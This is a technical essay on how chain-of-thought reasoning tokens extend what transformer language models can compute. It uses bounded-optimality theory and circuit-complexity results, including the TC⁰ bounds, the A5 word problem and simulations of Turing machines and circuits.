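# Chain of thought as part of the machine a language model runs on

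## What are the machine and the program when a language model is trained?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chain of thought is text that the model writes before it answers a question. The model rereads this text as it writes, so it can use its earlier steps in later ones. Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. Companies now train their strongest models to write them because they raise accuracy on mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. Part of the gain arises because a network that can write down and reread intermediate results can compute things that the same network cannot if it has to answer at once.

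*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) sets out the theory of bounded optimality, in which a program is optimal only relative to the machine that runs it. The best chess program for a pocket calculator would be a poor one for a supercomputer. If a language model's chain of thought is part of the machine, then the machine is larger than the network alone, and the behaviour that training should aim for may be different too. Whether it is part of the machine depends on what we take the machine and the program to be.

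### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network is nearly always a transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes layer by layer. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the sequence. Each layer in turn then transforms the whole sequence of vectors.

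Every layer has two parts. In the attention part, each position gathers information from other positions. The network computes a score s_ij for how relevant position j is to position i, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

It then computes a vector from each position j and adds a weighted average of these vectors to the vector at position i. In models that generate text, a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the sum in the denominator stops at i. The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software around it picks the next token, either the most probable one or a random draw. A forward pass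 is one run through all the layers, ending in one next token.

The network's weights are the numbers that determine how to score pairs of positions, what to average, and what the feed-forward part does. Training sets the weights. Both the weights and the number of layers stay the same while the model is in use. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. If each step of a problem needs the result of the one before, all the steps have to fit into the same stack of layers, however many steps there are.

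To write more than one token the model repeats the forward pass on its own output, a procedure with the name autoregressive decoding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write f for the function from a string of tokens to the next token, and define repeated decoding by

f^0(x) = x

f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where the dot joins two strings end to end. So f^1(x) is the prompt x with one new token after it, f^2(x) is that longer string with the token that the network produces on reading it, and f^k(x) is what stands on the page after k forward passes. The rule shows how little passes from one step to the next. The network that computes the hundredth token has access to the prompt and the ninety-nine tokens before it, and to nothing else. Real systems do keep a cache of intermediate vectors to save work, but as Levy, Elyoseph and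 colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out, the cache holds only what the network would recompute from the tokens anyway. They compare the situation to that of a person in front of a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who may add one word to the board in each interval.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Suppose a language model is asked to calculate 17 × 24, and "408" is a single token. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do the whole multiplication in one forward pass. When it can write first, it can work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two, using the results it has already written as input to later passes. Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes before its answer and reads back as input. The chain of thought, or "the chain" for short, is the whole sequence of these tokens.

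Researchers first got language models to write chains of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to go step by step. Reasoning models are trained to write them without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers from the time of GPT-5.5, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Each token requires a forward pass, so a chain of ten thousand tokens requires ten thousand passes through the stack of layers, one after another.

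Language models first learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. An outcome reward grades only the final answer, so, as Levy and colleagues stress, the reasoning tokens can take any form that helps the model get the answer right.

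### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian objected to perfect rationality, the standard by which researchers had judged AI systems. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Finding that action takes computation, and computation takes time, so no physical agent meets the standard outside trivial environments. Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that some real program does meet, and to state it they divided the agent into an architecture and a program.

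The architecture M is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes a program l, the agent's current internal state and the latest percept (whatever the agent observes at that moment), executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. In symbols,

M : L_M × I × O → I × A

where L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, I the set of internal states, O the set of percepts and A the set of actions. The action may be a null action, since a program can still be deliberating when the time step ends.

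Running l on M through a whole stream of percepts yields a behaviour, that is, a rule that says which action follows each possible history of percepts. Russell and Subramanian write Agent(l, M) for this behaviour. The behaviours that one can get out of M by choosing some program or other make up its feasible set:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Far fewer functions are feasible on M than are computable. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its values, but it is feasible on M only if some program returns each value at the moment the agent has to act on it.

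What remains is a measure of how well a program does. The designer supplies a utility function over histories of the world, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that program l brings about when M runs it in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible ones, with their probabilities as weights. The program itself need not contain any representation of the utility function, which belongs to the statement of the problem. A bounded-optimal program is then one that attains the maximum:

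l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M

A bounded-optimal program scores at least as well as any other program that the same machine can run. At least one such program always exists because L_M is finite, and there may be several. The definition depends on M, so a program is bounded-optimal only relative to a particular machine.

Chess shows how this differs from the older notions. Suppose the environment is tournament games against human grandmasters and M is an ordinary personal computer. Perfect rationality requires the best possible rule for choosing moves, regardless of M, and Russell and Subramanian claim that no program can play by that rule. Calculative rationality, the notion that most work in the field had relied on, requires only that the program eventually return the move that was right when it began to deliberate. A program that searches the game tree to the end meets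 this requirement and is easy to write, but it may take 10^50 times too long. Because an exhaustive search doesn't take the clock into account, the program loses on time before it returns a move.

Metalevel rationality is meant to fix this by counting the resources that deliberation uses. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should carry out the computations that lead to the best result after accounting for the resources they use. In chess with a time limit per move, these would be the expansions of the game tree that lead to the best move within the limit. But someone or something has to find those expansions, which is often harder than finding a good move, and the definition doesn't count the resources this search takes. Russell and Subramanian add that this notion would coincide with their own if the agent were designed for a single decision in a single situation.

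Bounded optimality counts all of the program's computation, including its decisions about what to compute, because all of it runs on M and takes up M's time. If the computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits, there are 2^(2^26) possible contents of that memory, a number with about twenty million digits. Most of them do not play legal chess. Among those that do, one or more will have the best expected score under tournament conditions, and any such program is bounded-optimal even though it will sometimes play a bad move. The definition guarantees that such a program exists but gives no method for finding it, and nobody has identified one. Russell and Subramanian's proofs concern much simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that works against deadlines or loses utility for each unit of time it takes. They also define a looser, asymptotic version, which allows a program some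 extra machine speed or memory before comparing it with others.

They maximise over programs, rather than over actions or deliberations as earlier writers had, because "it is over programs that designers have control." The same reason applies to neural networks, although what the designer controls there does not look like a program.

### Weights as the program

Andrej Karpathy, who was head of AI at Tesla when Boykis (2017) wrote about his essay *Software 2.0*, gave an early and influential version of the mapping. In ordinary software a programmer writes explicit instructions. With neural networks, he argued, the programmer writes only a rough skeleton, the architecture, which "identifies a subset of program space to search", and leaves it to training to find a point in that subset that behaves as desired. The weights are the code. Put into the terms of bounded optimality, the correspondence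 looks like this:

| In the definition | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Architecture M | The transformer's design: number of layers, width, attention, numerical precision |
| Program language L_M | All possible settings of the weights |
| Program l | The weights that training arrives at |
| Percept | The prompt |
| Action | The answer |
| Environment and utility | The mix of tasks and the rule for grading answers |
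| Internal state I | Nothing, so long as the model answers in one forward pass |

The language L_M is finite here too. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10^10 bits to set, about 240 times as many as the chess computer, and each way of setting them all is a program. There are too many programs to try one at a time, so training searches them by gradient descent, which changes all the weights slightly, many thousands of times, each time in whatever direction improves the score on the latest batch of examples.

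Training is an approximate search and may not end at l_opt. Russell and Subramanian bounded the shortfall from learning for their simple machines. Suppose a learning algorithm outside the agent supplies decision procedures that are each within ε of the best in their class, and estimates each procedure's quality to within ε_q. Then, with high probability, the program built from them falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. Gradient descent on a large transformer has no comparable guarantee.

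Russell and Subramanian count whatever the designer controls as the program. The question here is what training should produce, and training chooses the weights, so the weights are the program. A user who writes three pages of instructions into a prompt is also, in some sense, programming the trained network. For that user, the program is the prompt, and the weights are part of the machine.

Reasoning tokens, however, don't fit this scheme well. *Software 2.0* lists constant running time as an advantage of neural networks, because every forward pass takes the same amount of computation, while the running time of conventional code can vary with the path the data takes through it. This holds when one run of the program is one forward pass. But when a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, the running time depends on how much it writes, which depends on the weights and the question.

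It is also unclear which row of the table the tokens belong in. They are not the program, because training settles the weights once, while the tokens are generated by those weights and differ from one question to the next. They resemble percepts in that they enter the network the same way as the prompt, but percepts come from the environment and the model wrote these itself. They also resemble actions, since they leave the network the same way as the answer. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and Anthropic does the same even where it does not return the text to the customer. But they are odd actions under an outcome reward, because the grader does not score them and they change the environment only through the answer that follows.

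OpenAI wavers similarly in how it describes reasoning tokens. Its guide describes them as a third kind of token, "in addition to input and output tokens". They take up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in, and the system discards them between turns of a conversation. But when a model is partway through a series of tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a search engine), OpenAI advises developers to pass the reasoning back in so that the model can continue from where it was.

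That last piece of advice points to the remaining candidate, internal state, which is formally the best fit. In the definition, M returns an updated state at every step and takes it as input at the next, and a chain of thought plays this role. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the intermediate tokens as "a kind of recurrent state", and Levy and colleagues base their whole account on the same idea. But the architecture in the table has no internal state, because a transformer retains nothing between forward passes. The state exists only because the decoding software appends each new token and runs the network again, so anyone who classifies the tokens under I has already included the decoding loop in M.

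This leaves two machines to choose between. The one-pass machine, M_0, is the fixed architecture when it must answer with no reasoning tokens. An answer several tokens long still makes some use of the loop that feeds the model's tokens back to it, so M_0 is strictly one-pass only when the answer is a single token, such as yes or no. The extended machine, M_T, is the same architecture plus that loop, with a budget of T reasoning tokens. Both machines run the same weights, but Agent(l, M_0) and Agent(l, M_T) are in general different behaviours, and the best weights for one machine need not be the best for the other.

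The budget is a practical limit as well as a formal one. Developers who use OpenAI's models can cap the total number of tokens, and if a model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, they may pay for the tokens and get no visible answer. The model has then failed in the same way as the exhaustive chess program that ran out of time.

### Some terms from complexity theory

Comparing what M_0 and M_T can compute requires a scale of problem difficulty. Research on transformers uses the one from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n.

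A Turing machine is the standard model of step-by-step computation. It has a finite number of states and one or more tapes of cells. At each step it reads the cells under its heads, then writes, moves the heads and changes state according to a fixed table. For example, it can check whether a word is a palindrome by moving back and forth between the two ends, comparing the outermost letters first and working inwards.

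A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output, which is the number of steps that must run in sequence when everything else runs in parallel. Checking whether any of 1,024 bits is a 1 takes a tree of depth 10 if each gate has two inputs, but only depth 1 with a single 1,024-input OR gate. The definition of a circuit class therefore has to specify the kind of gate as well as the depth.

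TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates and AND, OR and majority gates that take any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of input bits. An obvious example is deciding whether more than half of the n bits are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size provably cannot solve this problem without majority gates. They also explain that the class suits transformers because a fixed number of layers behaves like a fixed depth, and because attention computes averages over many positions, which a circuit needs gates that can count to simulate.

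NC¹ allows more depth but smaller gates. Each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of levels. One problem in NC¹ is the word problem of A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements of five objects reachable by an even number of swaps. The task is to find the single rearrangement that results from applying a list of n of them in order. A circuit can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish a list of 1,024 elements in ten rounds. Nobody knows how to do it in a number of rounds that stays constant as the list grows. The problem is NC¹-complete, so a constant-depth solution with majority gates would give one for every other problem in the class.

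L is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. That much memory can hold a few counters or pointers into the input, but not a copy of it. For example, suppose each entry in a list names one other entry, and the problem is to decide whether following these references from entry s ever leads to entry t. This problem is in L because the machine only needs to remember the current entry and the number of steps so far.

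P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n, with no separate limit on memory. Horn-clause satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the P-complete problems. The input is a set of facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions such as "not both C and D", and the task is to decide whether they can all be true at once. The natural procedure derives new facts until no more follow, and it has to store every derived fact because any of them may trigger a later rule.

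Each of these classes contains the one before it: TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ P. Most specialists believe that all four differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still unknown even whether TC⁰ and P are equal. So the claim that no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size solves the word problem of A5 at every length is true only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

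## What do reasoning tokens let a transformer compute that one pass cannot?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the longest sequence of operations in a forward pass that each depend on the one before does not grow with the length of the prompt. Circuit complexity makes this limit precise and shows what changes when the model can read back its own output.

### Why one pass stays inside TC⁰

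The proof builds a circuit that computes exactly what the network computes. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual method, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and then joins the pieces. The method assumes that every number inside the network has c log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. That is just enough to identify a position in the input, since 20 bits cover about a million positions.

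Researchers call this assumption log precision, and it makes most of a layer easy to simulate with a circuit. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain its whole table of values and look up the answer in a constant number of levels. This works for multiplying two numbers, exponentials and division. The sum in attention is harder because it can have up to n terms, but majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. One layer therefore needs a fixed depth, and L layers need L times that depth. Doubling the prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the whole pass is in TC⁰.

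*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), an earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, attributes the limit to parallelism. Engineers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the computation runs in parallel, but a computation that parallelises this well has few sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any other architecture that scales equally well to face similar restrictions.

The TC⁰ bound on one pass depends on how the hardware rounds. Early proofs let the network add up all n numbers exactly and round once at the end, but real chips round after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the bound still holds with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers. They left open the case of floating-point numbers whose exponents get longer with the input. They also showed that if the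 number of bits stays constant as the input grows, one pass is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, and cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

TC⁰ is still a large class. It contains multiplication and division of n-bit numbers, so computing products like 17 × 24 does not in principle require a chain of thought, however long the numbers are. Li and colleagues also proved a converse, that one pass with log precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if the network's width may grow polynomially with n. We therefore have to look outside TC⁰ for something that one pass cannot compute.

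### The word problem of A5

The standard example is the word problem of A5, which asks for the product g_1 g_2 ⋯ g_n of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Many everyday tasks have the same form. A text describes a series of updates to a situation, and the reader has to work out the final one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) calls this state tracking. If five people keep changing seats in a story, working out who ends up where is a word problem of this kind.

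David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is NC¹-complete. His proof converts each gate of any NC¹ circuit into a list of rearrangements of five objects. If the gate's value is 0, the product of the list is the identity, which moves nothing. If the value is 1, the product is a five-cycle, which moves all five objects round in a ring. An input bit becomes a single rearrangement. For a NOT gate, the method appends the inverse of the five-cycle to the input's list, so that 1 now gives the identity and 0 gives a five-cycle.

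AND is the clever case. Suppose one list multiplies to σ when X is 1, and another multiplies to τ when Y is 1. The method strings together four lists, whose product when both X and Y are 1 is

σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹

If X is 0, the two σ terms become the identity, and τ cancels against τ⁻¹. If Y is 0, σ cancels against σ⁻¹. If both are 1, all four rearrangements remain. Let σ send 1→2→3→4→5→1 and let τ send 1→3→5→4→2→1. Applying the four rearrangements from left to right sends 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a five-cycle. Relabelling the five objects turns any five-cycle into any other, so the result can be used as an input to the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, and an NC¹ circuit has about c log₂ n levels, so the final list's length is around n^(2c), which is polynomial. A shallow circuit for multiplying long lists in A5 would therefore give a shallow circuit for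 everything in NC¹.

The trick needs a group in which the order of multiplication matters a great deal. Turns of a clock hand give the same result in any order, so σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹ is always the identity and the trick cannot encode AND gates. The same eventually happens in every solvable group, meaning one in which repeatedly taking products of this form ends with only the identity. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) recounts that the word problem of every solvable group lies in TC⁰, while that of every finite nonsolvable group is NC¹-complete. A5 is the smallest nonsolvable group. The conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain NC¹ is therefore equivalent to the claim that A5's word problem lies outside TC⁰, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out.

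The conjecture concerns growing lists. If it is true, the theorem rules out any fixed number of layers being enough for every length, unless the network's width grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem does not rule out a particular network that handles 1,024 elements in one pass. Ten rounds of pairwise combination are enough for that many elements, and large models have dozens of layers.

With reasoning tokens the task becomes easy. Give the model 60 tokens, one for each element of the group, and let it write the running product. Start with five objects in the order ABCDE and apply three rearrangements:

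- g_1 moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The order becomes CABDE.
- g_2 moves 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 3. The order becomes CAEBD.
- g_3 swaps places 1 and 2, and swaps places 4 and 5. The order becomes ACEDB.

Each of these orders corresponds to one of the 60 tokens, and the last is the answer. To write the next token, the model combines the previous token with the next element of the list, which requires only a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. The feed-forward part can store this table, which stays the same size however long the list is.

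### Exact lookup with the layer-norm hash

The running product still poses one difficulty, because after writing k products the model has to fetch exactly element k + 1 from the list. Attention is not naturally suited to this, since it produces weighted averages and a count therefore reaches the network only as a fraction. For example, a transformer can compute 1/i by attending equally to all i earlier tokens, with a value of 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. It cannot hold i itself, because i has no upper limit and the network keeps rescaling its vectors. If token 8 and token 12 both need to represent the number 3, one holds 3/8 and the other holds 3/12, and the fractions alone don't show that the counts are equal.

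Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the rescaling itself. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries and then scales it to a fixed length:

layer_norm(v) = (v − mean(v)) / ‖v − mean(v)‖

They define the layer-norm hash of two numbers by

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The four entries already have mean zero, so the operation only divides by the vector's length. Dividing both arguments by the same positive number therefore doesn't change the result, and φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1) for every positive i. We write φ_x for φ(x, 1). For example, token 8 computes φ(3/8, 1/8), token 12 computes φ(3/12, 1/12), and both get φ_3 = (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20.

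Attention compares vectors by their inner product, and for two hashes this is

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 and squaring gives (q − k)² = 0, so the product reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when q = k. A query for 3 scores 0.990 against 2, 1 against 3 and 0.997 against 4.

Those scores are close together, and ordinary attention would blend all three. The proof uses saturated attention, an idealisation that divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest nothing, so a lead of any size is enough. The lead over a neighbouring number shrinks roughly as 1/(2i⁴). Log precision can still represent it because the number of bits grows with the length of the text, but a fixed format cannot. In 16-bit half precision, for example, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the product of φ_8 and φ_7,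 which is about 0.99985, rounds to 1. The hash therefore shows that a suitable mechanism exists in an idealised network, but deployed models probably don't use it.

Merrill and Sabharwal use this lookup to prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a device that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The transformer uses n + 1 reasoning tokens for an input of n symbols. An automaton with 60 states can do multiplication in A5.

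### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is harder to imitate because its tape can grow long and the machine can change any part of it. Writing out the whole tape after each step would take many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead writes one token per step, which records only the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote, and the direction the head moved. There are finitely many combinations of these, so they can serve as a vocabulary. The tape's contents follow from the history of these changes.

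To produce the next token, a single forward pass does four things.

1. It finds the head. One attention head averages the moves in all i earlier tokens, with +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for the symbols of the prompt. Adding the current token's own move, divided by i, gives the head's position divided by i.
2. It hashes this position and looks for earlier tokens that wrote in the same cell. An earlier token's cell is the sum of the moves before it, without its own, because the machine writes first and moves afterwards.
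3. If several tokens wrote there, it takes the latest. If none did, the cell is blank.
4. The feed-forward part looks up the machine's rule for the current state and symbol, and the result is the next token.

The transformer doesn't need to copy the machine's input either. The prompt acts as a read-only tape, with token j as cell j, and the transformer reads it with the same kind of lookup.

Picking the latest write takes an extra device, since two writes to the same cell have the same hash and would tie. Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty that falls as the position j increases. It is roughly 0.7 times

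f(j) = 6 / (100 · j(j − 1)(j − 2)(j − 3))

for j of 5 or more, with values just under 0.001 for the first few positions. The model can compute f(j) in one layer from 1/j, 1/(j − 1), 1/(j − 2) and 1/(j − 3). The function always stays below 1/(2j⁴), which makes the penalty large enough to separate early writes from late ones and too small to let a neighbouring cell win.

Consider a toy machine with states A and B and the following rules.

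| State | Symbol under the head | Writes | Moves | Enters state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | x | right | B |
| B | blank | x | left | A |
| A | x | y | right | B |

The prompt has a start marker at position 0 and three input symbols at positions 1 to 3, which this machine ignores. The first reasoning token, at position 4, records the initial situation: state A, blank, no move.

In the first step, the pass that reads token 4 averages four earlier moves, all 0, and gets 0/4. The token's own move is also 0, so the head is at cell 0. No reasoning token comes before token 4, so the cell is blank. In state A on a blank, the rule is to write x, move right and enter B. Token 5 is therefore "B, x, +1".

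In the second step, the pass reads token 5. The five earlier moves average 0/5, and the token's own move adds 1/5. The hash is φ(1/5, 1/5) = φ_1, so the head is at cell 1. The only earlier reasoning token is token 4, which belongs to cell 0, and φ_0 · φ_1 is about 0.71. Attention still retrieves token 4's record, along with its hash φ_0, because no other record matches better. The network compares φ_0 with φ_1, finds a mismatch and treats cell 1 as blank. Reading a blank in state B gives token 6, "A, x, −1".

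*Third step.* The six tokens before token 6 contain one move to the right, so their average is 1/6. Token 6 moved left, which brings the total back to 0, so the query is φ_0. Two earlier tokens belong to cell 0. Token 4 recorded a blank there, and token 5 wrote an x. Both have an inner product of exactly 1 with the query, so the penalty determines which scores higher. With f(4) just under 0.001 and f(5) = 0.0005, token 4 scores 0.99929 and token 5 scores 0.99965, so the model retrieves the x. In state A, reading x produces token 7, "B, y, +1".

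The passes continue until a token records a halting state, and the model then copies out the machine's output. Simulating a machine that runs for T steps takes T reasoning tokens, plus one token for each output symbol. The network's size does not depend on T, but its precision has to grow with the logarithm of n + T.

### Tokens as gate values

Li and colleagues reach a similar result from circuits, with a simpler construction. Given any circuit with T gates, they number the gates so that each comes after its inputs. The model writes the value of each gate, 0 or 1, in that order. The proof puts the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs into the vector for each position. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward part computes the gate, and the result becomes the next token.

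Suppose a circuit has inputs x_1 and x_2, a gate 3 that computes NOT x_1, and a gate 4 that computes x_2 AND gate 3. The prompt is 0, 1. The vector at position 2 encodes that the next gate is NOT, applied to the token at position 1. That token is 0, so the model writes 1 as its third token. The vector at position 3 encodes that the next gate is AND, applied to the tokens at positions 2 and 3. The model reads a 1 from each position and writes 1 as its fourth token, which is the circuit's output.

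The construction works even when the circuit is far deeper than the network, because each pass has to evaluate at most one gate. Once the model has written a gate's value, later passes read it as input, without using any layers to compute it. Li and colleagues use this to explain a 2022 experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the chain of thought it replaced and did no better than when it answered at once. The dots gave the model extra passes but didn't carry any computed values forward to later ones.

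A constant-depth network with T reasoning tokens can evaluate any circuit of T gates, including one that computes the product of n permutations. Li and colleagues need only a constant number of bits of precision and vectors whose length grows with log n, which is enough to give every position a distinct label. But they allow a different network for each input length, because the position vectors contain the circuit, and the circuit for 100 inputs need not resemble the one for 101. Such families of networks are called non-uniform, and they can solve some problems that no Turing machine can. Part of the power in this theorem therefore comes from the information stored in the position vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, by contrast, runs a given Turing machine with the same weights at every input length.

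### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

Neither gate values nor records of head movements look much like the chains of thought that models write. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had earlier proved a comparable result for ordinary mathematical working. Their first task is to evaluate an expression with brackets and the four basic operations. To keep each number to a single token, they calculate modulo a prime p, so that only 0 to p − 1 occur. Modulo 11, a chain might run

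(7 + 6) × 5 − 4 = 2 × 5 − 4 = 10 − 4 = 6

where each stage carries out one operation and copies the rest. Their second task is to solve a system of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can answer either task directly at every length. Yet five layers are enough to write out the working for arithmetic, and four for the equations, with five attention heads per layer and vectors whose size does not grow with the problem. Feng and colleagues build these networks from a few basic operations. Attention can copy from the one earlier position that meets a condition, or average over several, and the feed-forward part can multiply and look things up in tables. They stress that a direct answer is hard because the arithmetic, though modest in amount, fits poorly into a few parallel stages. Writing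 out a chain increases what they call the network's effective depth in proportion to the chain's length.

They extend the result to dynamic programming, a family of methods that split a problem into many small ones and solve each from the answers to earlier ones. Edit distance is a typical case. It is the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. Let d(j, k) be the cost of turning the first j letters of one string, s, into the first k letters of the other, t. Then

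d(j, k) = min( d(j, k − 1) + a, d(j − 1, k) + b, d(j − 1, k − 1) + c·[s_j ≠ t_k] )

where a, b and c are the prices of the three operations, and the bracket is 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they agree. Two strings of 20 letters lead to 21 × 21 = 441 such values. The chain lists them in an order in which the three values on the right always come first, so each forward pass only has to find three earlier results and take a minimum. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant size can do this for any problem of the same general form, provided that the number of subproblems is polynomial and a small network can approximate each individual step.

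That last theorem applies to a model slightly different from a language model. To handle numerical values conveniently, Feng and colleagues let the network output a vector, round it to the nearest permitted value and feed it back in, without choosing a token from a vocabulary. Their results on arithmetic and equations do use tokens.

### What the constructions assume

| Construction | What the model writes | Precision | Attention | Other assumptions |
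|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, Turing machine | One change to the machine per token | Logarithmic | Saturated | Strict causal masking, projected pre-norm |
| Li and colleagues, circuits | One gate value per token | Constant | Softmax | A separate network for each input length |
| Feng and colleagues, arithmetic and equations | Ordinary mathematical working | Logarithmic | Softmax | Numbers modulo a prime; weights may depend on the maximum length |
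| Feng and colleagues, dynamic programming | Subproblems with their answers | Logarithmic | Softmax | Vectors in place of vocabulary tokens |

Softmax here means ordinary attention. The entries for the Turing machine also include strict causal masking and projected pre-norm. Under strict causal masking, a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, whereas standard models allow both. This lets the network sum, at each token, only the moves before that token's own. In many current models, layer normalisation rescales the whole vector as it enters each part of a layer. The hash has to normalise four numbers separately from the rest, so Merrill and Sabharwal use projected pre-norm, which lets the network pick out some of the vector's entries before rescaling them. They describe this as a slight generalisation of the standard design.

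The general conclusion doesn't depend on saturated attention, which looks like the least realistic item on the list. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also carry out any computation if the chain can be as long as necessary. For arbitrary inputs, their construction needs relative positional encodings, which give the network the distance between two tokens.

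Reasoning tokens add less power when a transformer has no information about position. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with softmax attention and a fixed floating-point format, but no positional encoding. These have the older design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. If such a network never stops writing, it ends up repeating a loop in which no token occurs twice. Whether it accepts an input can depend only on how many times each token occurs, and only up to some maximum count. It can check for exactly five a's, but not whether there are more a's than b's. It also cannot take order into account, so it cannot solve the word problem of A5 however long it writes. Li and colleagues also keep the precision constant and get a far more powerful machine, because their position vectors give each place in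 the sequence its own label. Writing reasoning tokens is therefore not enough, because a later pass must also be able to find the token it needs. Deployed language models do have positional information, so they avoid this particular limit.

The TC⁰ bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so it applies to any trained model, but the constructions show only that suitable weights exist. In the terms of bounded optimality, the feasible set of the extended machine M_T contains behaviours that no program can produce on the one-pass machine M_0 as inputs grow, assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their proof does not establish whether training reaches any of those behaviours.

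In small experiments, transformers trained to write out a chain of thought did much better than those trained to answer directly. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on worked solutions to arithmetic, linear equations, edit distance and longest increasing subsequence, and the models became almost perfect on all four. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with up to five layers. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects without a chain, accuracy was usually around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. Training on the running products raised it sharply. But in both studies the researchers wrote out every intermediate step for the model to copy, which is much more help than a model gets from a reward based only on its final answer.

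## How does computing power grow with the number of reasoning tokens?

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine using one reasoning token per step, so a longer chain of thought makes longer computations possible. This gives only a lower bound on how fast the transformer's power grows, because attention reaches the whole text at once and might let it do much more than one step per token. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also prove upper bounds on what a transformer can compute with a given number of tokens.

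### Limits in both directions

Let t(n) be the number of reasoning tokens that a transformer may write for an input of length n, and let CoT(t(n)) be the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with a chain of about that length. TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE(s(n)) is the class it can solve with memory proportional to s(n). Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

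TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and also that, for some constant k,

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME((t(n)² + n²) · (log n)^k)

Complexity theorists call the second bound soft-quadratic because it is quadratic apart from powers of log n. The left inclusion in the first line restates the simulation of a Turing machine. The other two come from simulating a transformer with a Turing machine.

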